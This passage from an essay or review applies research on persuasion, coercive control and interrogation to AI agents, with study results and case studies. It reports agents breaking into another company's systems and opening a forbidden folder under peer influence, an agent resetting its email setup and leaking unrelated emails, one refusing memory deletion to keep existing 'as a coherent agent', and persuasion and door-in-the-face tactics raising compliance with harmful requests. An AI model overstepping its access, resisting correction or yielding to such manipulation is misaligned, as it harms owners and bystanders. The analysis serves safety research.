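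The pressure prompt combines a demand, a promise to watch the model as it works, and a threat of unspecified bad consequences if the work isn't of the highest standard. In the second version, the user promises to review the work afterwards instead of watching. Neither version sets a deadline or asks for speed, so the experiment didn't test urgency. It therefore can't support the abstract's claim that framings "emphasizing urgency" caused the harm, or the discussion's comparison of the result with research on time pressure among programmers.

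The five models, which date from 2024 and 2025, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Four are Llama models and the fifth is Qwen 3 32B. They produced about 123,000 solutions to 1,055 contest-style problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and about 57,000 fixes for 485 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Most models ran three times per condition, but the significance tests use only the first run, so they include at most about 47,000 solutions and 22,000 fixes.

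The study reports two kinds of effect size. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors, and Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squares, the usual measure of variation. The table compares each tactic with the neutral prompt.

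| Measure | Contest problems | Real software issues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lower under both versions of pressure ($\eta_p^2$ = 0.015 for tactic, $d$ up to 0.25) | No significant effect ($p$ = 0.45) |
| Security warnings | More under both versions of pressure ($\eta_p^2$ = 0.02 for tactic, $d$ up to 0.30) | No significant effect ($p$ = 0.60) |
| Maintainability | No overall effect ($p$ = 0.89), but lower with exchange ($d$ = 0.20) | No significant effect ($p$ = 0.45) |
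| Share of comments | Lower with exchange and pressure, higher with legitimating ($d$ up to 0.28) | No significant effect ($p$ = 0.32) |
| Length of code | No significant effect ($p$ = 0.98) | Longer under pressure ($d$ = 0.21) |

The tactic accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in correctness on the contest problems, while the choice of model accounted for 11% on the real issues. The 1.5% understates the effect of pressure because it averages over seven other conditions that barely differed in correctness. If half of all answers pass a test, a $d$ of 0.25 would lower the pass rate by about 12 percentage points, which a programmer would notice. The security result concerns low-severity warnings from an automatic scanner, so it is less worrying than it sounds.

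Nothing comparable happened on the real software issues, but this is fairly weak evidence that pressure is harmless there. The measurements changed by an average of 27% from one run to the next, compared with about 1% on the contest problems, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

No tactic made the code significantly more correct than the neutral prompt did, not even rational persuasion, the most dependable tactic with people. Rational persuasion and pressure were both associated with more repetitive output in a hand-coded sample of 350 answers, although that sample came from the best and worst 5% of answers. So the results found with people carry over only for pressure, and only on one benchmark.

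### Cialdini's principles and forbidden requests

Experiments with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion are more informative about rule-breaking. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three smaller reasoning models from 2025. Every conversation included a request for help making a regulated substance. For each of seven principles, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. On average, the models complied with 35.3% of the requests in the control prompts and 51.3% of those in the prompts that used a principle.

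| Principle | What it relies on in people | Nearest tactic in Yukl's scheme | Control | With principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | Legitimating | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Wanting to act consistently with earlier choices | None | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Helping people who are pleasant or similar | Ingratiation | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Feeling obliged to return favours | Exchange | 24% | 31% |
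| Scarcity | Valuing what may soon be unavailable | None | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Copying what comparable people do | Coalition | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Favouring one's own family or group | Personal appeals | 23% | 45% |

The seven principles match Yukl's tactics only approximately, and none corresponds to pressure, the one tactic that clearly harmed code. Scarcity is the principle closest to urgency, which the coding study did not include. The scarcity prompt implied that the system would soon shut down, and it raised compliance by 9 points.

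Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, but the control results make it hard to credit the categories with much predictive value. In the seven control conditions, the same models received requests for the same kind of help, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point gap comes from incidental differences in wording and format, and it is larger than the effect of any principle. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking.

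Commitment had the largest effect, at 36 points. In that condition, the model first complied with an easier, related request, while the control had no earlier exchange. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the effect came from the model staying consistent with what it had just done or from having already answered any request at all.

The door-in-the-face technique, which Cialdini and colleagues described in 1975, is to make a large request, let the target refuse it and then ask for something smaller. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a class of institutions. Each model received the small request on its own, after refusing a larger version of it, after answering a harmless question on the same topic, and after refusing an unrelated request.

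The technique raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and by 14 to 26 points on three other Claude models. But compliance fell by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 23 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it did not change significantly on the remaining two models. Jordan had picked questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but this is unlikely to explain why Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded in opposite directions, since Gemini started from nearly the same level (24.7%).

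Like the six dimensions of *PropensityBench*, the category is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know the model. One part of the human pattern did appear on all nine models. They complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. The concession itself seems to raise compliance a little, but the refusal before it raises compliance on some models and lowers it on others.

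Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, granting an easier request beforehand raised the model's non-refusal rate from 32.7% to 65.8%, but in Jordan's, answering a harmless question beforehand lowered its compliance rate from 46.0% to 11.5%. The commitment effect therefore can't come only from having already answered something. The content of the earlier answer and its similarity to the next request also seem to matter.

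Jordan's results also depended heavily on what the small request was for. The technique brought no significant gain on requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan then rewrote 265 such requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time. If the tenant first demanded the whole ledger and then settled for one page, he would still be asking the agent to do something, so I would not expect the concession to help him much.

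### Conformity among agents

Coalition tactics are easier to test when an agent can see what others are doing. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, several actors gave the same wrong answer when asked which of three lines matched a standard line. Many participants then gave that answer too.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted this for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it preferred. It then chose between two of the candidate words (plus two fillers), first alone and then after reading that $n$ other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. If $s_0$ and $s_n$ are the shares of trials in which it chose that word, the conformity shift is

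$$\Delta_n = s_n - s_0.$$

With ten other participants, the average shift was 49 points towards a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted. It was 30 points towards a word that the model never wrote unprompted but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero towards a word with a very different meaning. Increasing the group from five to ten made little difference. Switching between two acceptable words to match others is hardly a failure. The result matters more for judgement calls, such as whether a disputed debt makes a ledger entry an error.

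*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave each of twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed it seven peers agreeing on a wrong one. In some conditions, the peers belonged to the model's own group or to another group, defined by colour, model family or whether they were human. The human figures come from a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues.

| Who gives the wrong answer | People who conform | Models that conform |
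|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| The target's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% |

Belonging to the same group increases conformity in models as it does in people, but the effect is much smaller. Without group labels, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, while the other eleven averaged about 11%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the overall conformity rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels.

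*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that, unlike the previous two, involved a forbidden act. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. It was allowed to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with scripted messages from ten teammates.

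The agent opened the restricted folder less often when teammates pressed it to. It did so in 33% of runs without such pressure, but in only 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one asked it to return a favour. In runs where nobody asked the agent to do anything, but teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, violations rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight.

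The insistent teammates had also claimed that several of them had read the file, so hearing about others' violations can't by itself explain the difference. Perhaps the agent treated an argument as an attempt to influence it and a reversal as evidence about how the rule worked in practice. These results come from one scenario with one unnamed model, so the exact figures may not generalise. But Yukl defines influence tactics as intentional attempts to influence someone, and the strongest effect came from something that doesn't fit that definition.

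An incident in July 2026 suggests that this can happen outside an experiment. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after hundreds of them had found a way to exchange notes. In one published message, an agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Laurmaa's experiment, by contrast, the agent never cited its teammates as a reason for any of its more than 400 violations, so an agent's explanations may not reveal its teammates' influence.

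### Learned cues or human weaknesses

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that influence tactics work on models as cues learned from human text. Certain kinds of reply tend to follow demands and threats in human writing, and a model learns this association when it is trained to predict text. A threatening prompt can then lead to terse or careless code without the model understanding or fearing the threat. A rival explanation is that training models to behave like helpful, cooperative people also gives them some of those people's weaknesses. Meincke and colleagues think both processes contribute.

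The learned-cue explanation is plausible, but so far it predicts little because it can account for both shorter and longer answers under pressure. Deaconu and colleagues expected coercive language to go with shorter, more task-focused answers. When pressure instead made the code for real software issues longer, they suggested that urgency might prompt exhaustive answers that head off further questions.

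Comparing the same model before and after its later training would help separate the two explanations. If the cues come from text, a model that has only learned to predict text should already write worse code after a threat. If the weakness comes from later training, the effect should start small and grow with that training. The comparison would have to measure the quality of work or the accuracy of answers, because a model with no safety training refuses too rarely for changes in its refusals to be informative. Researchers could also train two small models on text that differs only in how people respond to threats, and check whether the models respond to threats differently.

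Jordan's reversal between model families is some evidence that later training plays a role, because large models presumably learn from much of the same public text. This evidence isn't decisive, since developers also choose different text, and Haiku 4.5 differed from the other Claude models even though they share a developer.

Some results don't fit either explanation, because both lead us to expect models to resemble people. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the same group as a wrong majority made almost no difference to models. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct answer from an ally in another group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

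## Coercive control: guilt, isolation and gaslighting

*Coercive control* is a pattern of behaviour by which one person, usually an intimate partner, takes away another's freedom over months or years. An influence tactic can fit into one message, but researchers looking for anything like coercive control in the treatment of AI agents have to read whole conversations, because each message may look reasonable by itself.

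### A pattern that removes freedom

Courts long treated domestic violence as a series of assaults and assumed that the victim could make free choices in between. Evan Stark's *Coercive Control* (2007) rejects that assumption. Stark regards domestic abuse as a crime against liberty, according to *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* (Tolmie, Smith and Wilson, 2023). *Coercion* means violence and intimidation, which force the victim to comply. *Control* works indirectly, through isolation, deprivation, exploitation and the regulation of daily life, which make the victim dependent on the abuser. The publisher's summary of Stark's book mentions food logs and rules about dress and speech.

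Abusers find these tactics by trial and error, using what they know about their partner, so the mixture differs from couple to couple. Tolmie and colleagues describe Terri Friesen, a New Zealander whose partner didn't let her socialise or go shopping. She ran away about ten times, and each time he came after her with other men and guns. He also told her he knew her thoughts, and eventually she was frightened enough to believe him.

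The *power and control wheel* is an older diagram of a similar pattern. A domestic abuse programme in Duluth, Minnesota, created it in the 1980s from accounts by women with violent partners. Physical and sexual violence form the rim, and the eight segments inside name other tactics, such as isolation, economic abuse and threats. The segment on emotional abuse includes making a woman feel guilty and making her think she is crazy.

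### Biderman's list

Part of this thinking comes from research on prisoners of war. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), the social scientist Albert Biderman drew on long interviews with American airmen who had returned from Chinese captivity after the Korean War. About half of the 235 men had direct experience of attempts to make them confess to things they had not done. Many people expected him to report some new technique of "brainwashing". He found methods that police and inquisitors had used for centuries, and sorted them into eight groups:

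- isolation
- monopolising the prisoner's attention
- exhaustion
- threats
- occasional indulgences
- demonstrations of total power and knowledge
- degradation
- enforcement of trivial demands

Biderman left out torture on purpose. He thought that physical pain was neither necessary nor especially effective, and attempts at coercion that included violence were particularly likely to fail. Captors instead made many prisoners stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case for a week with only brief breaks. A prisoner in this position struggles mostly against himself. As long as he obeys, he also believes that his captor can do something worse, which may not be true.

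Biderman distinguished getting a prisoner to comply from teaching him *how* to comply. The interrogators seldom said what they wanted him to confess, so he had to guess and learn from what they rejected. None of the airmen became the ideal repentant criminal, and none who faced long and intensive pressure resisted completely. Biderman's scale of responses therefore has many steps in the middle, such as agreeing to comply but not doing so, or alternating between confessing and retracting. Experiments on AI agents usually record only whether the agent broke the rule, so they would miss most of these intermediate responses.

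We can't tell from the list which method works best, because the captors used the methods together and the evidence comes from interviews with no comparison group. Biderman also inferred each method's purpose from its effect on the prisoners, and he warned that the captors probably thought about their actions differently.

*The Measurement of Domestic Abuse* quotes Judith Herman's observation that hostages and abused partners both experience "terror, intermittent reward, isolation, and enforced dependency". According to *Women Are Safe Only When They Are Free and Equal*, the term "coercive control" was used for hostages and prisoners of war before Stark applied it to couples. *Perceptions of Psychological Coercion and Human Trafficking in the West Midlands* reports that researchers have since found much of Biderman's list in the accounts of trafficking victims.

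Others have extended coercive control to workplaces. SVRI's *Workplace Coercive Control* describes it as a strategy that limits one subordinate's autonomy and ability to succeed, through isolation, humiliation, gaslighting and sexual harassment. Spencer (2024) makes a similar case in *Coercive control begins at home, but it doesn't stop there*. Stark was sceptical about applying the concept beyond intimate relationships. Measurement is a problem even within intimate relationships. AIFS, an Australian research institute on families, found that only 4 of 13 sampled studies used a validated measure of coercive control. Anyone coding pressure on AI agents with these categories therefore has no agreed instrument to borrow.

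### Gaslighting

The word *gaslighting* comes from a story best known from the 1944 film *Gaslight*, in which a husband dims and brightens the lamps and tells his wife that she is imagining it. *The Sociology of Gaslighting* (Sweet, 2019) defines it as attempts to create a "surreal" environment by making the other person in an intimate relationship seem or feel crazy. It is common in violent relationships. In a 2014 survey of 2,500 women who had called an American domestic violence hotline, 73.8% said a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind, and just over half said a partner had threatened to tell the authorities they were crazy.

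Sweet argues that gaslighting depends on inequalities outside the relationship, whereas psychologists usually explain it by what happens between the two people. An abuser can draw on the stereotype that women are irrational, or on a victim's insecure position as an immigrant, and institutions that should help the victim may then believe the abuser. On this account, anyone can use manipulative tactics, but they become abuse only where power is unequal.

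Popat and Pandey (2026), in *Workplace gaslighting*, reviewed definitions from many disciplines and separated the behaviour from the experience. The behaviour trivialises the target's work or concerns and can cause harm. Whether the target ends up doubting their own memory or judgement depends mainly on how much power they think the other person has. Criticism backed by evidence does not count as gaslighting, even if it is unwelcome. In an earlier paper, also called *Workplace gaslighting*, Kukreja and Pandey (2023) developed a 12-item questionnaire from three samples totalling 679 employees.

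The separation is useful for studying AI agents because a researcher can classify what someone said to an agent without deciding whether the agent can feel confused. The researcher could measure the effect on the agent separately, by checking whether it withdraws a correct statement about what happened.

An agent is harder to mislead than a person about what it said earlier in the same conversation, because it can usually check the words in its context. It is easier to mislead about previous conversations, because it may have only its notes. If the tenant tells the letting company's agent that it promised yesterday to delete the ledger, and its notes don't cover that conversation, the agent has no record to check his claim against. The stereotype is also different, because people know that language models make things up. An accusation that the agent has invented or forgotten something will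 therefore often be plausible, and sometimes true.

### The agents in *Agents of Chaos*

The study by Shapira and colleagues, which ran in February 2026, has the fullest record of guilt used as pressure on an agent. Its six agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran day and night, kept notes in memory files, and could edit those files, including their own instructions. The researchers wanted to show which failures were possible. They did not estimate how often each one happens, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

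Ash, the agent that disabled its own email client in the first case study, ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Natalie, who was not its owner, asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, and did so after she approved the idea twice. Chris had to reinstall the software, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

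Natalie asked Ash to keep something from its owner, the one person who could have told it that the reset was a bad idea. Isolation in an abusive relationship removes the same kind of help. Natalie did not threaten or blame Ash or send it an angry message, but it still made a disproportionate concession, so guilt cannot be the only cause of such concessions.

### The guilt case, step by step

The seventh case study began with a real mistake. Ash had named six researchers without their consent in a published account of its first week of sending emails. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel that this violated his privacy. The table shows the exchange that followed.

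| What Alex did | What Ash did |
|---|---|
| Said he was extremely upset about the post | Apologised and offered to redact his name or remove the list |
| Dismissed the offer and demanded the full document | Provided it |
| Demanded that it delete all researchers' names from its memory | Deleted names, email addresses and descriptions of their research |
| Demanded to see its memory file | Refused to show the whole file, but offered a record of what it had removed |
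| Demanded that it delete the whole file | Offered to, then refused because this was disproportionate |
| Told it to leave the server | Agreed |

Ash's reversal over the memory file gave Alex a reason to accuse it of lying. A second researcher, Adam, then found another inconsistency. Ash had said the record was gone, yet in a private conversation it acknowledged knowing Alex. The names were gone from its files but were still in the context of its current session. Ash explained this correctly, but the explanation sounded like an excuse, and Alex used it to press further.

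Ash agreed to leave the server, but only an administrator could remove it. In a revised account on their website, Shapira and colleagues add that Alex objected when Ash answered other people while it waited, and told it that he felt more violated the longer it stayed. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute anyone and replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

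The one thing Ash would not give up was its memory file. Alex offered forgiveness if Ash deleted the whole file, but Ash refused, saying it would cease to exist "as a coherent agent". Ash still refused when another agent argued that wiping a memory is not the same as dying.

For more than an hour, Ash kept committing to leave. Then Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it to leave. Ash immediately said it would stay.

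On the project's home page, Shapira and colleagues write that the agent complied after "12+ principled refusals", but the paper describes no such run of refusals. Ash made its first offer at once and granted most of Alex's requests as he made them. The "dozen" in the paper refers to the times Ash announced that it was done talking. The home page gives the impression that Alex slowly wore down a firm agent, but in the paper Ash was accommodating almost from the start and became firmer on one point.

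Some of the concessions were reasonable. A considerate person would redact a name from a post, and perhaps also delete private notes about people who never agreed to them. Leaving the server was clearly disproportionate, because it would have deprived Chris and everyone else of the agent over one complaint. Shapira and colleagues write that Ash stopped responding to uninvolved users, and call this a self-imposed denial of service. But they also report that it kept replying to newcomers, so the loss of service was probably partial.

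### Why Ash gave way

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that Ash confused making amends with obeying. Each time Alex rejected a remedy, Ash looked for a larger one, and it had no standard for deciding when it had done enough. They suspect that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress produces this weakness. The exchange resembles what Biderman called teaching the prisoner to comply, since Ash could learn from Alex's first rejection only that its offer was not enough. Like the prisoners standing at attention, Ash did much of this to itself. It had volunteered its first remedies, and Alex could have done little if Ash had stopped offering more.

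Shapira and colleagues contrast this with their fifteenth case study. A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, and claimed to be their owner, Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's chat and email accounts and told them to stop listening to the "fake" Andy. Both agents refused at once. Mira noted that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, which are typical of attempts to isolate someone. The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof. Doug replied that accepting these would let the researcher decide what counted as proof.

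The two agents were more confident than their reasoning justified. To check the story, they relied on the chat account reported stolen in the email. Its user confirmed that he was Andy, but an impostor would have said the same. The agents then reassured each other, although both were relying on that account. If Andy really had lost his accounts, he would have had no way to win back their trust.

According to the paper, the emotional attack succeeded "precisely because" Ash had done something wrong, while the false story failed because the agents recognised the pattern. This is plausible, but the two cases can't establish it because they differed in other ways. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Ash on Kimi K2.5, so the models may explain the different outcomes. The false story was a single story sent by email with some follow-up, while the emotional attack was a long public argument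 with several people. Alex's first demands were also fairly reasonable, while the impostor's request was not.

Other attempts to manipulate Ash are a better comparison. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after flattery and assurances that nobody would be hurt. It did not give in to everyone who kept asking, so it may have given in to Alex because of the guilt or because Alex's requests looked more innocent.

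To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same agent many times, with a real mistake in half the runs and a false accusation in the other half. The complainant would either accept the first reasonable remedy or reject it, and would write either calmly or in distress. If guilt matters, distress should produce larger concessions when the mistake is real than when it is not. If Ash was mainly following whoever spoke last, whether the mistake was real should make little difference. One message from Chris reversed an hour of commitments, which is consistent with the second explanation. Shapira and colleagues also observe that their agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

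### The methods of control, applied to agents

The table lists the methods of control with fairly clear equivalents for agents. Exhaustion and threats come later because they raise separate questions about a system that does not tire and may not feel fear.

| Method | With people | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Tested on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Cutting off friends, family or fellow prisoners | Requests to hide things from its owner or distrust its owner's messages | Only in single cases |
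| Monitoring | Checking a partner's movements, meals or spending | Logging, or a promise to watch it work | Only together with demands or deadlines |
| Deprivation | Withholding food, sleep or money | Missing tools, memory or information | Yes |
| Degradation | Insults, humiliating punishments, denial of privacy | Insults in a message | Not separately in the experiments covered so far |
| Occasional kindness | Favours between threats | Praise or forgiveness between accusations | Single favours only |
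| Trivial demands | Enforcing petty rules | Small requests before a larger one | Yes, in short conversations |

*Isolation* worked in the case of the secret password, if that counts as isolation, and failed against Doug and Mira. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it works. It may affect models less than people. Having an ally made almost no difference to the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, so taking allies away may not matter much either. Losing contact with the owner is probably more serious, because Ash changed course as soon as Chris wrote to it.

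Both pressure prompts in the coding study by Deaconu and colleagues combined *monitoring* with a threat, so the monitoring may have contributed nothing to the harm. *PropensityBench* likewise combined closer checks with shrinking deadlines.

The evidence for *deprivation* is better, although it concerns obstacles to the work and not suffering such as a prisoner's hunger. It comes mainly from the faulty tool results in Jiang and Tang's preliminary study, because the "resource deprivation" in *PropensityBench* was only described in messages.

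*Degradation* is hard to isolate because people who insult an agent usually also want something from it. Alex's accusations of lying, for example, came with demands. A clean test would add insults to a request and change nothing else. Biderman's explanation of why degradation works may not carry over to agents, since he thought it made resisting more damaging to a prisoner's self-esteem than giving in.

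*Occasional kindness* appeared twice in *Agents of Chaos*, with opposite results. Alex's offer of forgiveness did not persuade Ash to erase its memory. In another case, a researcher spent part of a night blaming Ash for problems with its email, some of which were real. The next morning he praised it and then said he was running out of time. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents as well, it sent the text of nine of the unrelated emails. Blame, praise and urgency all came before the disclosure, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. Meincke and colleagues found that a single favour raised compliance modestly, but a single favour is different from kindness that comes and goes.

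*Trivial demands* are supposed to build a habit of compliance. The nearest evidence is the large commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues found, but Jordan's results suggest that such an effect depends on what the small request is. Any such "habit" lasts only as long as the earlier exchange stays in the model's context or notes.

A deeper difficulty is that owners routinely do most of these things to agents. An ordinary agent can talk only to the people its owner allows, works under constant logging, lacks tools it could use and follows detailed rules about small matters. If a coder labels all of that coercive control, the label will apply to nearly every agent, including those that never fail. The categories could help forecast failure only if they recorded a change, such as a stranger persuading an agent to stop reporting to its owner.

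### Dependence, shared history and exit

Coercive control works on people because the victim depends on the abuser, often for money or a home. Survivors in *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself* described a "domestic captivity" in which they came to feel unable to trust or act on their own judgement. Ash did not depend on Alex for anything. Chris provided its server access and tools and kept it running. An owner who pressured an agent would be much more like Stark's abuser than an angry stranger is.

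Over years, an abusive partner learns what works, and the victim learns too, often becoming skilled at predicting danger. Someone who attacks an agent can learn from every attempt, but the agent may start the next conversation with no memory of the last. After the night of complaints about email, Ash told the researcher that it did not remember their conversation, so he supplied a transcript. Ash then apologised again for the mistakes recorded there. In another case, a researcher reworded an instruction each time Ash refused it, until Ash complied. This resembles the trial and error that Stark described, but it took much less time and only the researcher kept track of earlier attempts.

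The comparison is weakest when it comes to escape. Terri Friesen's partner found her each time she left, and Tolmie and colleagues stress that police and other services often fail women in her position or make things worse. Ash could not leave either, but its owner could end the episode with one message, without having to persuade Alex of anything.

Shapira and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here without a way to opt out of responding. A mute function would have let Ash keep its promise to stop talking and avoid some of the later argument. But an agent that has to reply can still give the same short refusal every time, and the lack of a mute function does not explain why Ash agreed to leave. A quick way to reach the owner would probably have helped more, though it would not protect an agent whose owner was asleep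 or was the one applying the pressure.

### Whether to call it abuse

Shapira and colleagues see "clear signs of gaslighting" in the way people treated Ash, and suggest that we can understand the exchange as an abusive dynamic that imitates human ones. They also say that their descriptions of agents make no claim about inner experience. Calling the exchange abuse is still useful because it draws attention to the sequence of messages. A filter that checked Alex's messages one at a time would find a man justifiably upset about his privacy, but someone who knew the human pattern would notice that no remedy satisfied him.

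However, the case fits poorly with the definitions of gaslighting used for people, and "guilt" is a more accurate label for this pressure. Sweet's definition requires unequal power, and Alex had little power over Ash. He could not remove Ash from the server, while Chris's message implies that Ash could have removed him. Popat and Pandey exclude criticism that has legitimate grounds, and Alex's original complaint was true. He exaggerated when he called Ash a liar, but he did not invent its contradictions. Ash made the misleading statement about what had happened when it said the record was gone.

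The only observable harm was to Chris and to people who wanted to use the agent. Whether Ash itself could be a victim depends on whether a model has anything like distress, which this case can't settle. Calling every manipulation of software "abuse" could make the word less useful to people like Friesen, who use it to describe years of violence and fear.

The label "gaslighting" would be easier to defend if an owner secretly edited an agent's memory and then told it that nothing had changed, because the owner would have real power over the agent and would be giving it a false account of the past. None of the sixteen case studies describes an owner doing this.

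## Interrogation: repeated questions, suggestion and false confession

Alex's complaint about Ash was true, so that case can't tell us how Ash would have responded to a false one. Interrogation researchers can test this in people by accusing both participants who broke a rule and participants who didn't, then comparing how many in each group confess. Of the three bodies of research on people, theirs is the most useful for forecasting failures because it measures how a tactic affects whether the target's answers are true.

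A false answer from an agent usually makes its work worse. Suppose the letting company's agent recorded the tenant's payments correctly, but he accuses it of losing one. If his asking three times leads it to admit to a mistake it didn't make, the company may write off a debt he owes.

### Accusation, sympathy and evidence

Kelly and colleagues sort 71 interrogation techniques into six domains. An interrogator can build rapport, manipulate the context (such as the room or the time of day), provoke emotions, confront the suspect, offer to collaborate, or present evidence. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in messages to an agent. Manipulating the context would mean controlling the text the agent sees. This is close to situational pressure, except that an interrogator acts on purpose, while situational pressure can arise without anyone intending it, as when a tool fails.

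Most experiments use the two older and coarser divisions that Palo Alto University also describes. One separates *maximisation* from *minimisation*. An interrogator who maximises tries to frighten the suspect by making accusations, rejecting denials and exaggerating how serious the situation is, sometimes with false evidence. An interrogator who minimises offers sympathy and excuses and plays down the offence. The Reid technique, the most influential approach in American police training, combines the two. It leads up to asking the suspect to choose between a terrible and a forgivable version of the crime, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?"

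Minimisation can imply a promise of leniency while sounding kind. In experiments from 1991, Kassin and McNall showed people the transcript of a murder interrogation. Those who read a version in which the detective blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence, as if he had offered one. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, point out that American courts usually reject confessions obtained by explicit promises but accept those obtained by minimisation. Sympathy makes the consequences of confessing seem milder rather than making the consequences of refusing seem worse, so on its own it isn't pressure in the sense used so far.

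The other division is between accusatorial and information-gathering methods. An accusatorial interrogator presumes guilt and wants a confession, so accusatorial methods include both maximisation and minimisation. An information-gathering interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then tests it against the evidence.

### The cheating experiment

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) paired each student in the study with a woman who secretly worked for the researchers, and asked the two to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the "guilty" condition, but not the "innocent" one, the woman asked the student for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone. The researchers analyzed data from students in the "guilty" condition only if they helped her.

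An experimenter who did not know which students had cheated then accused each student of sharing answers. He said the professor was upset and asked the student to sign a confession, repeating the script up to three more times if the student refused. He also used minimisation with some students, offered some a deal, did both with some and did neither with the rest. Under the deal, the student could settle the matter by coming back for an unpaid session instead of leaving it to the professor.

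The ratio of true to false confessions measures how much a confession is worth as evidence:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Multiplying the odds of guilt before a confession by $R$ gives the odds after it. The last column of the table applies this to a group in which half the people are guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio | Confessions that are true if half are guilty |
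|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% |

The first ratio is fragile. The analysis covered 296 students in eight groups, about 37 per group, so 6% is about two people. One more false confession in that group would have lowered the ratio from 7.67 to about 5.7. The drop to 2.02 is harder to explain by chance, because 43% is about sixteen people.

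With true confessions counted as hits and false ones as false alarms, the signal-detection formulas from the first section give a sensitivity of 1.5 with neither tactic, 1.7 with a deal, 1.8 with minimisation and 1.3 with both. Bias changes much more, from 0.8 (reluctance to confess) with neither tactic to −0.5 (readiness to confess) with both. The tactics therefore seem to have made both guilty and innocent students more willing to sign, which fits Russano and colleagues' finding of no significant interaction between tactic and guilt. Once most guilty people are confessing, though, extra pressure mainly adds false confessions. Adding a deal to minimisation raised true confessions by 6 percentage points and false ones by 25.

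The students were not always aware of the influence. Minimisation had a large effect on both innocent and guilty students, but only the innocent students reported more pressure when the experimenter used it (5.2 out of 10, compared with 3.5 without it).

Later experiments broadly support the conclusion. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 of them, mostly with American college students. The odds of a false confession were about three times as high with accusatorial methods as with direct questions, and 4.4 times as high as with information-gathering methods. Accusatorial methods did not produce more true confessions than information-gathering methods; the estimate was lower, but not significantly so.

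Knowing which method an interrogator used therefore helps predict whether an innocent person will confess. The evidence is weaker for minimisation alone. Kassin and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 2.61 for false confessions with minimisation compared with direct questions, but Catlin and colleagues found in their review that this difference was not significant and that only the comparison with information-gathering was.

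### Yield and shift

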